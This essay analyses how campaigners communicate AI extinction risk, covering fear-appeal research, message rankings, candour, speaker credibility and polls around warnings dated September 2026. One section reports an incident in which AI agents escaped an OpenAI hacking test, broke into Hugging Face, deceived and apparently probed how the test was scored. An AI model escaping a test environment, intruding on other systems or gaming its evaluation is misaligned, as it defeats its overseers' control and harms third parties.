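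*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of survey answers, found that people's support for legal regulation of AI depended largely on whether they thought existing policy went far enough. Being more aware of AI did not translate directly into support. The data are correlational, so people may also call current rules too weak because they already want stricter ones.

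People must also find the proposed response acceptable. Roniger notes that Republicans rated the risk higher than other people did but supported regulation less. An assurance that a federal agency would keep AI safe is unlikely to convince someone who expects federal agencies to fail that the risk can be reduced. That person might even doubt the danger because they dislike the solution, an effect called solution aversion.

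Stronger emotion alone may not lead to action. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports an experiment in which American parents read AI-written letters about climate change, framed as coming from the future and personalised around family ties. The letters stirred the parents' emotions but did not make them engage more in climate action. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the experiment was large, which makes a lack of participants an unlikely explanation. The parents may have found letters from an algorithm implausible, or they may have been moved but still seen no point in acting.

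### Rewriting a frightening message

The two messages below are constructed examples, which nobody has tested. The first offers only a threat:

> AI companies are racing to build machines smarter than any human. They don't know how to control them. These machines could kill everyone you love.

The second keeps the threat but adds a specific response and reasons to think it might work.

| Sentence | Part of the model |
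|---|---|
| AI companies are trying to build machines smarter than any human, and they don't know how to control them. | Susceptibility: why it could happen |
| If they lose control, everyone could die, including you and your family. | Severity, and susceptibility again |
| Congress could stop companies from training more powerful models until independent inspectors approve their safety plans. | The response |
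| Training these models takes enormous data centres, so inspectors would know where to look. | Response efficacy: why the law could work |
| Aircraft makers already need government approval before a new design can carry passengers, and flying is very safe. | Response efficacy: a similar rule that works |
| Phone your senator's office this week and ask for this law. | What the reader should do |
| Staff keep track of what callers ask for. | Response efficacy: why the call could help |
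| It takes two minutes, and you don't need to be an expert. | Self-efficacy |

The smoker only has to believe that quitting would protect her, whereas readers of this message have to believe both that the law would work and that their call would help pass it, so the message needs a reason for each. If the message has to be shorter, Bigsby and Albarracín's results suggest cutting its last sentence first, because most people know they can make a phone call and are more likely to doubt that it would achieve anything. Asking for a single call also fits Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that fear appeals worked better for one-off actions (0.43) than for repeated ones (0.21).

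The aircraft comparison is the easiest part of the message to attack, because engineers know how to test a wing but nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI system has dangerous goals. Informed readers who notice this may trust the rest of the message less, and credibility mattered in Roniger's study. It would be more honest to say that inspections could catch some dangerous systems and give researchers time to develop better tests.

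### Whether repeated alarm numbs people

One objection to frightening messages is that people get used to them. Someone who has heard for years that AI might kill everyone, and hasn't seen it happen, may stop listening. The meta-analyses provide little evidence about this, because most of the experiments they cover used a single message.

Tannenbaum and colleagues' data include three small experiments, published between 1969 and 1977, that compared one exposure to a frightening message with several.

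| Experiment | One exposure | More than one |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz (1969) | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Kirscht and Haefner (1973) | 0.22 | 0.06 after two, −0.10 after three |
| Skilbeck and colleagues (1977) | −0.99 | −1.23 |

Results were worse with repetition in all three experiments, as the objection predicts. But each figure comes from 60 people or fewer, and even with the experiments combined, a difference this large could easily be chance. None of the experiments was about AI or lasted for years.

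The repeated surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory and YouGov give some evidence that frequent warnings since 2023 have not numbed most people, because neither awareness nor concern fell. The warnings could still have numbed people enough to slow the rise in concern, and real incidents may have hidden this effect. Warnings about catastrophe also don't seem to make people worry less about other things, since the University of Zurich experiments found that they did not reduce concern about AI's present harms.

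Campaigners may gain nothing by making a moderately frightening warning more frightening. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in 21 samples and found no benefit from the extra fear (−0.05). The margin of error was wide, so a modest gain or loss is possible.

Fatalism differs from numbness because a fatalist may still be very afraid. Trippenbach and colleagues say that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and fatalism could be one reason. Repeated warnings might cause fatalism if people also keep seeing proposed remedies fail, as the call for a six-month pause did in 2023. News of even a partial success, such as Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, could do more to counter fatalism than another description of the danger.

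## Leading with extinction or with nearer harms

Campaigners who fear that AI will kill everyone disagree about what to talk about first. Some would open with extinction, which worries them most, and others with nearer harms such as lost jobs, chatbots that hurt children and data centres that strain a town's water supply.

PauseAI leads with extinction. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group argues that it can organise "a focused constituency" fast enough to make a difference, as long as it is ready before a political opportunity arises. In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder who is new to AI safety argues for leading with nearer harms. The founder accepts that extinction matters but doesn't expect the public to mobilise around it. Lobbyists have most influence over technical rules that few voters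 notice, and lose much of it once an issue starts to decide elections. Campaigners therefore need a lot of voters, and the founder thinks they will find more of them by talking about children, livelihoods and the environment.

Some people talk about nearer harms because those are what worry them. In the AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, the institute's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, objects to the power that AI gives technology companies and the people who run them. Others don't want a popular movement at all. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, warns that advocates who try to start one are "summoning spirits" they can't control.

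### Eighteen messages, ranked by Americans

Trippenbach and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

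Jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score, while inequality, mental health and extinction did worse, with extinction last. The paper's summary calls extinction the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

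The researchers used best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person saw 15 screens, each with four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling message on each. This prevents people from giving every message the top score, as they can on an ordinary rating scale.

1,063 people saw 60 messages each, which makes 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each of the 18 messages. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of showings. If people picked a message as best 700 times and as worst 1,200 times, it would score (700 − 1,200) ÷ 3,540, or about −0.14. Scores can range from −1, if everyone always picked the message as worst, to 1, if everyone always picked it as best. If people picked at random, each message would be picked as best about 885 times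 and as worst about 885 times, and would score about zero.

Every screen has one best message and one worst, so the scores must average about zero. Some messages will score below zero even if all are persuasive. The invented figures below show how many more people might sign a petition after reading a message than after reading nothing.

| Theme | If all the messages work | If most of them don't |
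|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +12 points | +2 points |
| Children | +10 points | +1 point |
| Extinction | +6 points | −3 points |

Both columns would produce the same ranking. In the first, a campaigner who talked about extinction would gain supporters, though fewer than if she had talked about jobs. In the second, talking about extinction would lose her supporters. Trippenbach and colleagues can't tell these cases apart because every group in their study saw a message. Roniger's Oxford experiment included a group that saw none, and her articles about catastrophic AI risk raised support for regulation. That makes the first column more plausible, at least for what people say they support.

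The participants were also predicting their own behaviour, since nobody asked them to sign anything. In the AI Impacts survey, people's opinions of the arguments poorly predicted which ones changed their estimates. Focus groups give another reason to doubt the result for jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

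With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also lower a whole theme's average. This happened to mental health, where one message read "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average would have been zero. The researchers argue that theme mattered more than style, but someone may still write a better message about extinction than their three.

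The modest score for weapons of mass destruction fits poorly with the researchers' theory that people reject extinction messages because they can't bear to think about death, since such weapons also kill on a vast scale. The researchers suggest that worries about global security raised the score, and they point out elsewhere that schoolchildren learn about Hiroshima. Perhaps people can face the idea of mass death when they can picture how it would happen.

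### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, has tested similar themes in Britain. Its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposed showing different groups of people different AI harms, then measuring what they said they would do and what they actually did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a preregistered randomised trial that the lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The lab combined the results into an index of willingness to act.

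| Harm | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The founder doesn't explain how the lab calculated these scores, so it's unclear what the 14 means. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests the lab scored the other harms relative to the most effective one. Suppose 20% of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 21% after reading about extinction and 27% after reading about the environment. Extinction adds one percentage point and the environment adds seven, so an index based on these gains would give extinction a 14. An index based on the total share who signed would give it a 78. The 14 therefore doesn't show that 14% of readers were willing to act, or that extinction produced one seventh as many signatures as the top-scoring harm.

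The founder also reports that over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a promise to sign one. But this figure covers the whole trial, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the others. If the lab used eight groups, as it had proposed, each had about 430 people. With about a quarter signing, the margin of error on the difference between two groups' signing rates would be about six percentage points, so chance could hide or create a modest difference.

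Social Change Lab had a view on which harms to lead with before it ran the trial. In an opinion piece for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it noted that Geoffrey Hinton's fears about the end of humanity had not been enough to start a movement, and called for people who could describe AI's threats "in human terms". Registering the plan in advance limits how much that view could affect the analysis, but it can't ensure that the texts about each harm were equally good.

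In the trial, willingness to act went with anger, a harm that was arriving soon, and concern for other people. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Frightened people in Roniger's experiment were more likely to support a pause, but fear may be enough to make someone favour a rule without making them act. Anger may also partly reflect an existing inclination to act. If anger does cause action, campaigners could try to provoke it with an extinction message too, by describing companies that keep building systems their own staff think could kill everyone.

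The news probably affected the results. The researchers noticed more anger about child safety in people's written comments in the week the chatbot Grok made headlines for producing sexualised images of real people. The trial also took place before the AI incidents of summer 2026 and the warnings that September, so leading with extinction might work better now.

Jobs came first in the American study but well behind the environment in the British one. The American study had no environmental theme, and the two also differed in method and country. Extinction came last in both, which is fairly good evidence that it is a weaker opening than most for the average person.

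The founder sees the same pattern in real campaigns. PauseAI's London march drew about 300 people, while a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a march, and the townspeople were asking for something their local officials could grant. If they acted because they thought they could win, a winnable demand about extinction might also have drawn more people.

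### Five countries and a disputed trend

Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Of respondents, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Yet people ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of several things making life less secure rather than as a separate problem, so they care about it when it affects a problem they already have.

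Seismic also looked for people who would be easy to mobilise. It asked respondents to place themselves between fifteen pairs of opposing statements, then sorted them into twenty groups by their answers. Two groups were both worried about AI and politically active. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs. The "World Guardians", about 31 million, are older and better off, and worry more about society and future generations. Some of their concerns, such as AI making decisions in war (57%), are close to the extinction argument.

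Seismic picked these groups partly because they already sign petitions or go to protests, so they might respond to many kinds of message. The message test reported results only by age, sex and vote, so a campaigner can't assume that the World Guardians would also put extinction last.

Writers have also used the survey to support conflicting claims about whether people still worry about losing control of AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says Seismic found that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey, among others, as evidence that concern was holding steady at around 60%. Seismic did its fieldwork in a single month, so the earlier figure presumably came from another survey. Differences in wording or in the countries covered could explain much of the supposed fall.

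The steady figure is more credible. Two of the researchers who report it work for Seismic, and they had good reason to mention a halving of concern, because it would have strongly supported their argument that extinction messages fail. Neither figure covers the period after June 2025. YouGov's American polls, which run to September 2026, show no such fall in concern about extinction. To Thema Online's *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that the share of adults in Britain who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. That question covers every kind of risk, but the answers give no sign that worry about AI has collapsed.

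### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics of the Center for AI Safety's statement thought it would distract people from harms AI is already causing. If they are right, every extinction message draws attention away from those harms, even when it persuades people.

Hoes and Gilardi designed their headline experiments to test this claim. People who read extinction headlines worried more about catastrophe than people who read nothing, and just as much about present harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. If the headlines were a distraction, their readers should have worried less about present harms. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the dangers of AI.

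The experiments are weaker evidence about politics. Participants could rate every harm as highly as they liked, but parliaments have time for only a few bills and newspapers have limited space on the front page. A minister who spends a year on a treaty about superintelligence may have to postpone a law on biased hiring software, even if voters are worried about both. Critics concerned about that kind of distraction would need to study legislation, news coverage and research funding. The experiments also used only a handful of headlines, and years of exposure could have a different effect.

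Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for campaigners who lead with jobs or children. Those campaigners hope that people who first worry about a nearer harm will come to worry about extinction too, but people might instead conclude that chatbots and unemployment are the whole problem.

### From a job or a data centre to a law about extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to keep extinction in mind, and they expect pressure over nearer harms to produce laws that also reduce the risk of extinction. For instance, a teenager's suicide after talking to a chatbot might lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Once governments have inspectors and legal powers, they can use them to look for more dangerous faults. The researchers compare this with how campaigns about clean air, wildlife and energy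 grew into general environmental policy, though they say the comparison is not a prediction.

How much a campaign would help depends on what it demands.

| Demand | Nearer harm | Effect on the risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits for chatbots | Harm to children | Almost none, since companies can go on building the same models |
| Retraining, paid for by a tax on replacing workers | Lost jobs | Very little, unless the tax is high enough to slow development |
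| Refusing permission for a data centre | Water use, electricity bills | Little, unless companies can't build elsewhere |
| Safety tests before release | Harm to users | Possibly large, if inspectors also test for dangerous abilities |
| Independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | Several | Possibly large, if auditors examine systems still in development |

The public already supports some demands of both kinds. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which more than half of respondents supported the retraining and the tax. Two thirds wanted AI companies closely regulated even if that slowed development, and such regulation could reduce the risk of extinction. But a politician who wants to calm people worried about their jobs can offer the retraining alone.

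Data centres raise the same problem. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* counts over 800 community groups in 49 American states and says that local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. Protests on that scale could slow AI development. But a company can satisfy many of the protesters by recycling its water and paying for its own power, and the system it trains there would be just as dangerous.

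Even a good law on nearer harms might apply too late to prevent loss of control. To protect children, it is enough to test a chatbot before the public can use it. But the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, so a rule about public releases might not have covered them. In a comment on Transformer, one writer makes a related argument that loss of control isn't an extension of job losses, because it involves an AI acting against the people who oversee it.

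The founder cites some precedents for narrow campaigns leading to broad rules. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, and her father campaigned for change. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, which ministers have since extended to AI chatbots. The law grew well beyond the original case, but it still deals with harm to people who use online services. A law to stop companies from building an uncontrollable system would have to go much further.

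California comes closer to the pattern the founder hopes for. In 2025 it passed a law on companion chatbots and, in the same session, one that requires the most advanced AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But the second law addressed catastrophe directly, and the founder says such lawmaking has so far gone ahead mostly without a mobilised public, so anger about chatbots may not have produced it. California's example suggests that legislators will sometimes act on catastrophic risk even when few voters demand it.

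The founder calls this overlap the least proven part of the argument. Researchers could test some of it cheaply by showing each person a message about jobs, a message about extinction or no message, then asking whether they support inspections of unreleased systems. If the jobs message raised support only for retraining, campaigners could not rely on it to produce the laws they want most.

### From "mobilises less" to "should not be said"

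Campaigners may have reason to keep talking about extinction even if it is the weakest of the six themes for the average American, partly because a campaign doesn't always need the average person. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people who read about jobs sign a petition, while only 30 of 1,000 who read about extinction do, but five of those 30 go on to volunteer every week for a year. The jobs message is better for a petition, but the extinction message may be better for starting an organisation. PauseAI's plan to organise a focused constituency relies on people like those five, whom an average could easily hide.

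Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that three years of prominent warnings about extinction have produced no mass movement. This doesn't count heavily against the message, because warnings rarely start a movement if nobody gives people something to join. According to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, almost no major AI safety organisation has done any activism or coalition-building, and until recently PauseAI was the only exception its author knew of. Transformer likewise describes a field that has worked mostly behind the scenes, in AI companies, government and think tanks.

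There is some evidence that warnings about extinction change what people do. In an Opinium poll reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four British adults said warnings of a threat to humanity had made them use AI less or stop using it. In the same poll, 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18% wanted to stop it altogether.

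But people aren't always good at explaining their own behaviour, and a question that mentions the warnings makes them more likely to give the warnings as their reason. In the British study that To Thema Online describes, 42% of people said they deliberately limited their use of AI, and the most common reason they gave was privacy and security. That study predates the September warnings, so people's reasons may have changed by the time of the poll. Using a chatbot less is also different from writing to a member of parliament.

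Different audiences may need different openings. Someone who thinks the extinction argument is wrong could still join a campaign about harm to children, but would probably stay away from one that is only about extinction. But the founder, who wants to keep extinction out of mass campaigns, praises the small British group ControlAI for winning over more than a hundred parliamentarians by talking about extinction. If a government is to write rules against loss of control, somebody has to explain why ordinary product safety isn't enough.

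### Candour about one's main concern

A campaigner who thinks extinction is the greatest danger can talk about jobs without saying anything false. She may sincerely believe that AI will put people out of work and that governments should help them. But her listeners will probably assume that jobs worry her most, and if she knows this and doesn't correct them, she is misleading them.

Whether a campaigner raises extinction or nearer harms first matters much less than whether she hides one of them. A doctor can discuss the cough that brought a patient in before the shadow on the X-ray. But if she treats the cough and never mentions the shadow because patients find it upsetting, she has made a decision that belonged to the patient. A campaigner who thinks everyone may die has a similar duty to say so, at least to people she is asking for help.

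Concealment could also hurt the campaign. The founder writes that "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones", meaning that people can work together without sharing the same beliefs. This is common, and there is nothing wrong with it when each side knows what the other wants. But residents fighting a data centre over their water supply might feel used if they learned that their new allies cared little about water and would drop the fight once the company accepted safety inspections, and the company's lobbyists would have a strong motive to tell them.

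A campaigner who speaks plainly about extinction may persuade few people that day but may also make it easier for others to speak, an advantage that a message test can't measure. Fear of ridicule already keeps some worried people quiet. If everyone who fears extinction talks about jobs instead, each of them will see few others who seem to share the fear. The subject will then seem stranger, and messages about it will do even worse in the next test.

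Leading with extinction also exposes the argument to criticism. When someone says plainly that AI could kill everyone, sceptics can ask how, and listeners can compare the answers. If she campaigns only on nearer harms while hoping for laws to prevent extinction, nobody can challenge her main argument.

Candour doesn't require her to open every conversation with the end of the world, or to pretend that nearer harms don't matter to her if they do. She could say something like this, which is a constructed example that nobody has tested:

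> I'm worried about what AI will do to jobs in this town. I'm even more worried that companies will build something they can't control, and that it could kill us all. I want the government to inspect these systems before they become that powerful, and I want it to help people who lose their jobs in the meantime.

The message starts with a harm people recognise and makes the speaker's priorities clear in the second sentence. It makes two separate demands, so a retraining scheme alone wouldn't appear to meet both. Someone who cares only about jobs can support the second demand and reject the first, knowing what the speaker wants. Researchers have tried moving from present harms to future ones in focus groups. But the message tests described here compared the themes separately, so they can't show whether mentioning extinction would drive away people won over by the first sentence.

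## Who gives the warning, and the effect of real incidents

People may not believe a speaker even when she is candid. Most can't check for themselves whether an AI system could escape human control, so they judge the speaker by whether she knows the subject, whether she is usually honest, and whether she gains anything if they believe her.

A speaker's interests matter because a warning is good evidence only if the speaker would probably have kept quiet had there been no danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She expects the head of an AI company to warn of the danger 90% of the time if it is real and 60% of the time if it isn't, since a warning makes his product sound powerful. His warning should therefore raise her estimate only to about 14%. If she expects an employee to resign in protest 20% of the time when the danger is real and 2% of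 the time when it isn't, such a resignation should raise her estimate from 10% to about 53%.

The figures are invented, and the second calculation gives the employee's warning too much weight, because journalists interview the person who resigns and not the colleagues who stay. If 2% of a thousand employees would resign over a danger that wasn't real, journalists would still have about twenty alarmed people to interview.

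In late September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, including 45% who had none. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, even though AI was not a polarised issue.

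### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. According to SmarterArticles, he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why on X, accusing both companies of racing towards an AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Prospect reports that when Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* the next day that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god."

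Politicians and company heads responded within days. Blaze Media reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in favour of slowing AI development, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, which President Trump rejected because he wanted America to lead the AI race. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a far-right former Trump adviser, were the main speakers at a forum in Washington on 15 September.

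The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll, completed on 20 September, in which 69% of Americans reported following the calls from big AI companies to slow development. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether, because most thought the United States had to compete with China and expected AI to help medicine.

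In the Prospect article, Philip Ball finds it odd that Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, set all this off, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made similar claims in a 2014 book. Ball suggests that Coxon's post was the final straw for people who were already uneasy. Coxon had also just given up his job, which Bostrom had not needed to do.

Coxon is well placed to report what his colleagues believe because he worked with them, although the Los Angeles Times points out that he had been at Anthropic for only a few months. Knowing how to build an AI model doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction, which also depends on biology, military systems and how governments respond. The three men's warnings are also not three independent pieces of evidence, because Coxon and Hubinger had worked at the same company and Hinton was commenting on Hubinger's number.

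### Whether the warnings advertise AI

Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in the Fortune article *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction help to sell AI, whatever the speaker intends: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." He thinks investors will pay enormous sums only for an enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end the human race.

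Coxon anticipated the suspicion and wrote in his post that it was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a warning can be both sincere and good for business. He also grants that the danger may be real, and his argument is only about how the warnings work.

He points out that investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI after similar warnings in March 2023, when Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause. The warnings therefore didn't frighten investors away, but they may not have attracted any either, because AI products also improved a great deal in those years.

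Serazio's own research gives a reason to doubt him. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The advertisers evidently thought AI would sell better as a helper than as a threat. Nearly one in four British adults told Opinium that warnings about humanity's survival had made them use AI less or stop using it, so the warnings would be poor advertising to users. Serazio could answer that they are aimed at investors, who may like a product that frightens its users.

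Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity", according to a leaked copy reported by the Los Angeles Times. The company didn't explain the warning, so the newspaper's columnist offers three possible reasons for it. Anthropic may have been prudent, because Amodei had spoken of the danger before and leaving it out would have looked strange. It may have been "doom-bragging", the columnist's term for boasting about a product's power by warning of it. Or it may have wanted to distract investors from an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. Prudence is the simplest explanation, since companies routinely list every serious risk in a prospectus so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one.

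Altman, however, seems to have put off listing OpenAI. *Politico* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that he said the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about safety. The delay would be surprising if he were stoking fear to make money. But companies postpone listings for many reasons, and citing safety could look better than admitting to weak demand for the shares.

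Ball's complaint is broader than Serazio's. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, so that journalists assume the people who make the technology know best and rarely ask where their claims come from. He is right that journalists should ask. But the industry can't have imposed the whole story, as his article claims it did, because two of his own examples, the philosopher Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, had no AI to sell.

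The suspicion is much more reasonable about a chief executive shortly before a stock market listing than about an employee who has just resigned. Listeners can also look at what the speaker asks for. A company head who wants inspectors in his own laboratories is asking for something that could cost him money, whereas one who wants to restrict only his competitors is not.

### Speakers and expert agreement in experiments

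To measure how much the speaker matters, a researcher could give everyone the same warning and randomly attribute it to a company head, a former employee, a professor or a military officer. Any difference in the answers would come from the speaker. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* comes fairly close to this design. The institute tested how American voters, 71% of whom expected AI to affect society badly, responded to messages from prominent people with strong opinions about AI. But prominent people say different things, so a message may do well because of the words, the person or both.

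Other researchers have tested consensus messages, which tell people that most experts agree. They often start from the gateway belief model, a theory first applied to climate change. According to the theory, people who learn that experts agree first correct their idea of what experts think, then change their own beliefs, and then become more willing to support action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which such messages increased support for AI that serves the public good.

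Expert agreement can therefore influence what people think of AI, but these messages made them like it more. Campaigners who fear extinction would struggle to write an honest equivalent, because experts disagree about the risk. Most of the AI experts in Field's survey thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many thought people overstate them. Campaigners who reported only the first finding would mislead people, who might trust them less after learning of the second. Expert opinion also came last among the arguments AI Impacts tested.

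### Replacing executives with an incident

The research firm Engagious compared warnings from company heads with a real incident, though not in a controlled experiment. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message, so researchers can see which sentences they like. Engagious held one round on 28 and 29 July 2026 and another on 13 and 20 August.

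In the first round, the script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced their warnings with a description of what had happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

That July, AI agents had escaped from an OpenAI test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Neither company knew at first. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

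Most of the participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious says that catastrophe now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals, whereas people in the first round had regarded it as conjecture. It recommends a four-step message.

| Step | What the speaker talks about |
|---|---|
| Current problems | Jobs, data centres, harm to children, privacy and the feeling that AI is dehumanising |
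| Emerging problems | The break-in at Hugging Face, and the agents' deception |
| Future problems | People using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI threatening humanity by itself |
| Government action | Six specific safeguards |

The safeguards would have the Department of Energy test AI systems for risks, make companies report worrying incidents, and require a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. They would also tighten export controls on AI chips, let states pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing, and give citizens more say over data centres.

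Either adding the incident or removing three speakers whom many people distrust could explain the better result in the second round, because Engagious made both changes in the same revision. It also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made people who were already thinking that less resistant. Participants did bring up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI didn't believe about themselves. To separate the effects of the speakers and the incident, a researcher would need at least four randomly assigned scripts, with the speakers, with the incident, with both and with neither.

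Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the work. It calls a script about the benefits of AI the "opposition" script, which suggests that its client wanted more regulation. Focus groups are small, and a participant who hears someone else gasp may become more alarmed. Participants' comments can show what confuses or annoys people, but they can't show how many Americans would react the same way.

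The result is still plausible. A listener who distrusts Altman has little reason to accept his forecast, but she doesn't need to trust him to accept that the break-in happened. The break-in also gives her a recent example that comes easily to mind, though it is only partial evidence for the larger claim. It showed that agents could get out of a test and cooperate in an attack that nobody had ordered, not that AI could defeat every attempt to stop it or would kill anyone. Engagious writes that conjecture had become reality, but that is true only of the computer break-in.

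### Support for safeguards without fear of catastrophe

People in the first round supported the six safeguards whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A much larger Quinnipiac poll supports this finding. In it, 86% of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 25% were not and about 2% gave no answer. Even if everyone who was concerned or gave no answer supported the standards, they would make up only 75% of respondents. The other 11 percentage points must have come from people who weren't concerned, so at least 44% of that group supported the standards.

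Campaigners who want only these safeguards may not need to convince anyone that AI could kill everybody. But people who support testing because of fraud or faulty products may be satisfied with tests that don't look for signs of an AI escaping control. They may also drop their support sooner if the tests are expensive.

Conservatives in the focus groups reluctantly accepted government action. They preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. This fits the research on solution aversion. Liberals also liked the specific measures, but some expected companies to ignore them or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was overseeing the regulators.

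Some conservative men feared that American rules would not restrain China, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement. A speaker who talked only about domestic inspections would not address their main objection.

### Polls before and after

Pollsters asked few questions in exactly the same words before and after the events of summer and September 2026. The figures below are for the United States and come from YouGov, the Existential Risk Observatory and Reuters/Ipsos.

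| What people said | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (liberals) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (conservatives) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 |
| Named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction | 24% in December 2025 | 34% after the summer incidents |
| AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% in August 2026 | 39% in September 2026 |

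The large rise among liberals took place over three years, so the September warnings can explain at most part of it. The Observatory's two rounds were closer together, but its samples are small, and AI was in the news for many other reasons between the rounds.

Reuters/Ipsos asked its question in two consecutive months, so it is the best test of the September warnings' effect. The Straits Times reports that 39% was the highest share since the series began in March. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August one was about as large, the three-point rise could easily be due to chance. The question was also about AI's present effect on society, so somebody who had just become afraid of extinction might still think that AI was doing no harm so far.

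Quinnipiac found even less change. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. This question has the same limitation, since a person can find chatbots useful and still fear later AI systems.

In the last week of July, before Coxon resigned, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the comparison could hide a small change, but the warnings don't seem to have changed people's views much.

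YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes rising worry in Britain in the week of the warnings. Worry there had been growing since 2023, so the timing alone can't show that the warnings caused the rise.

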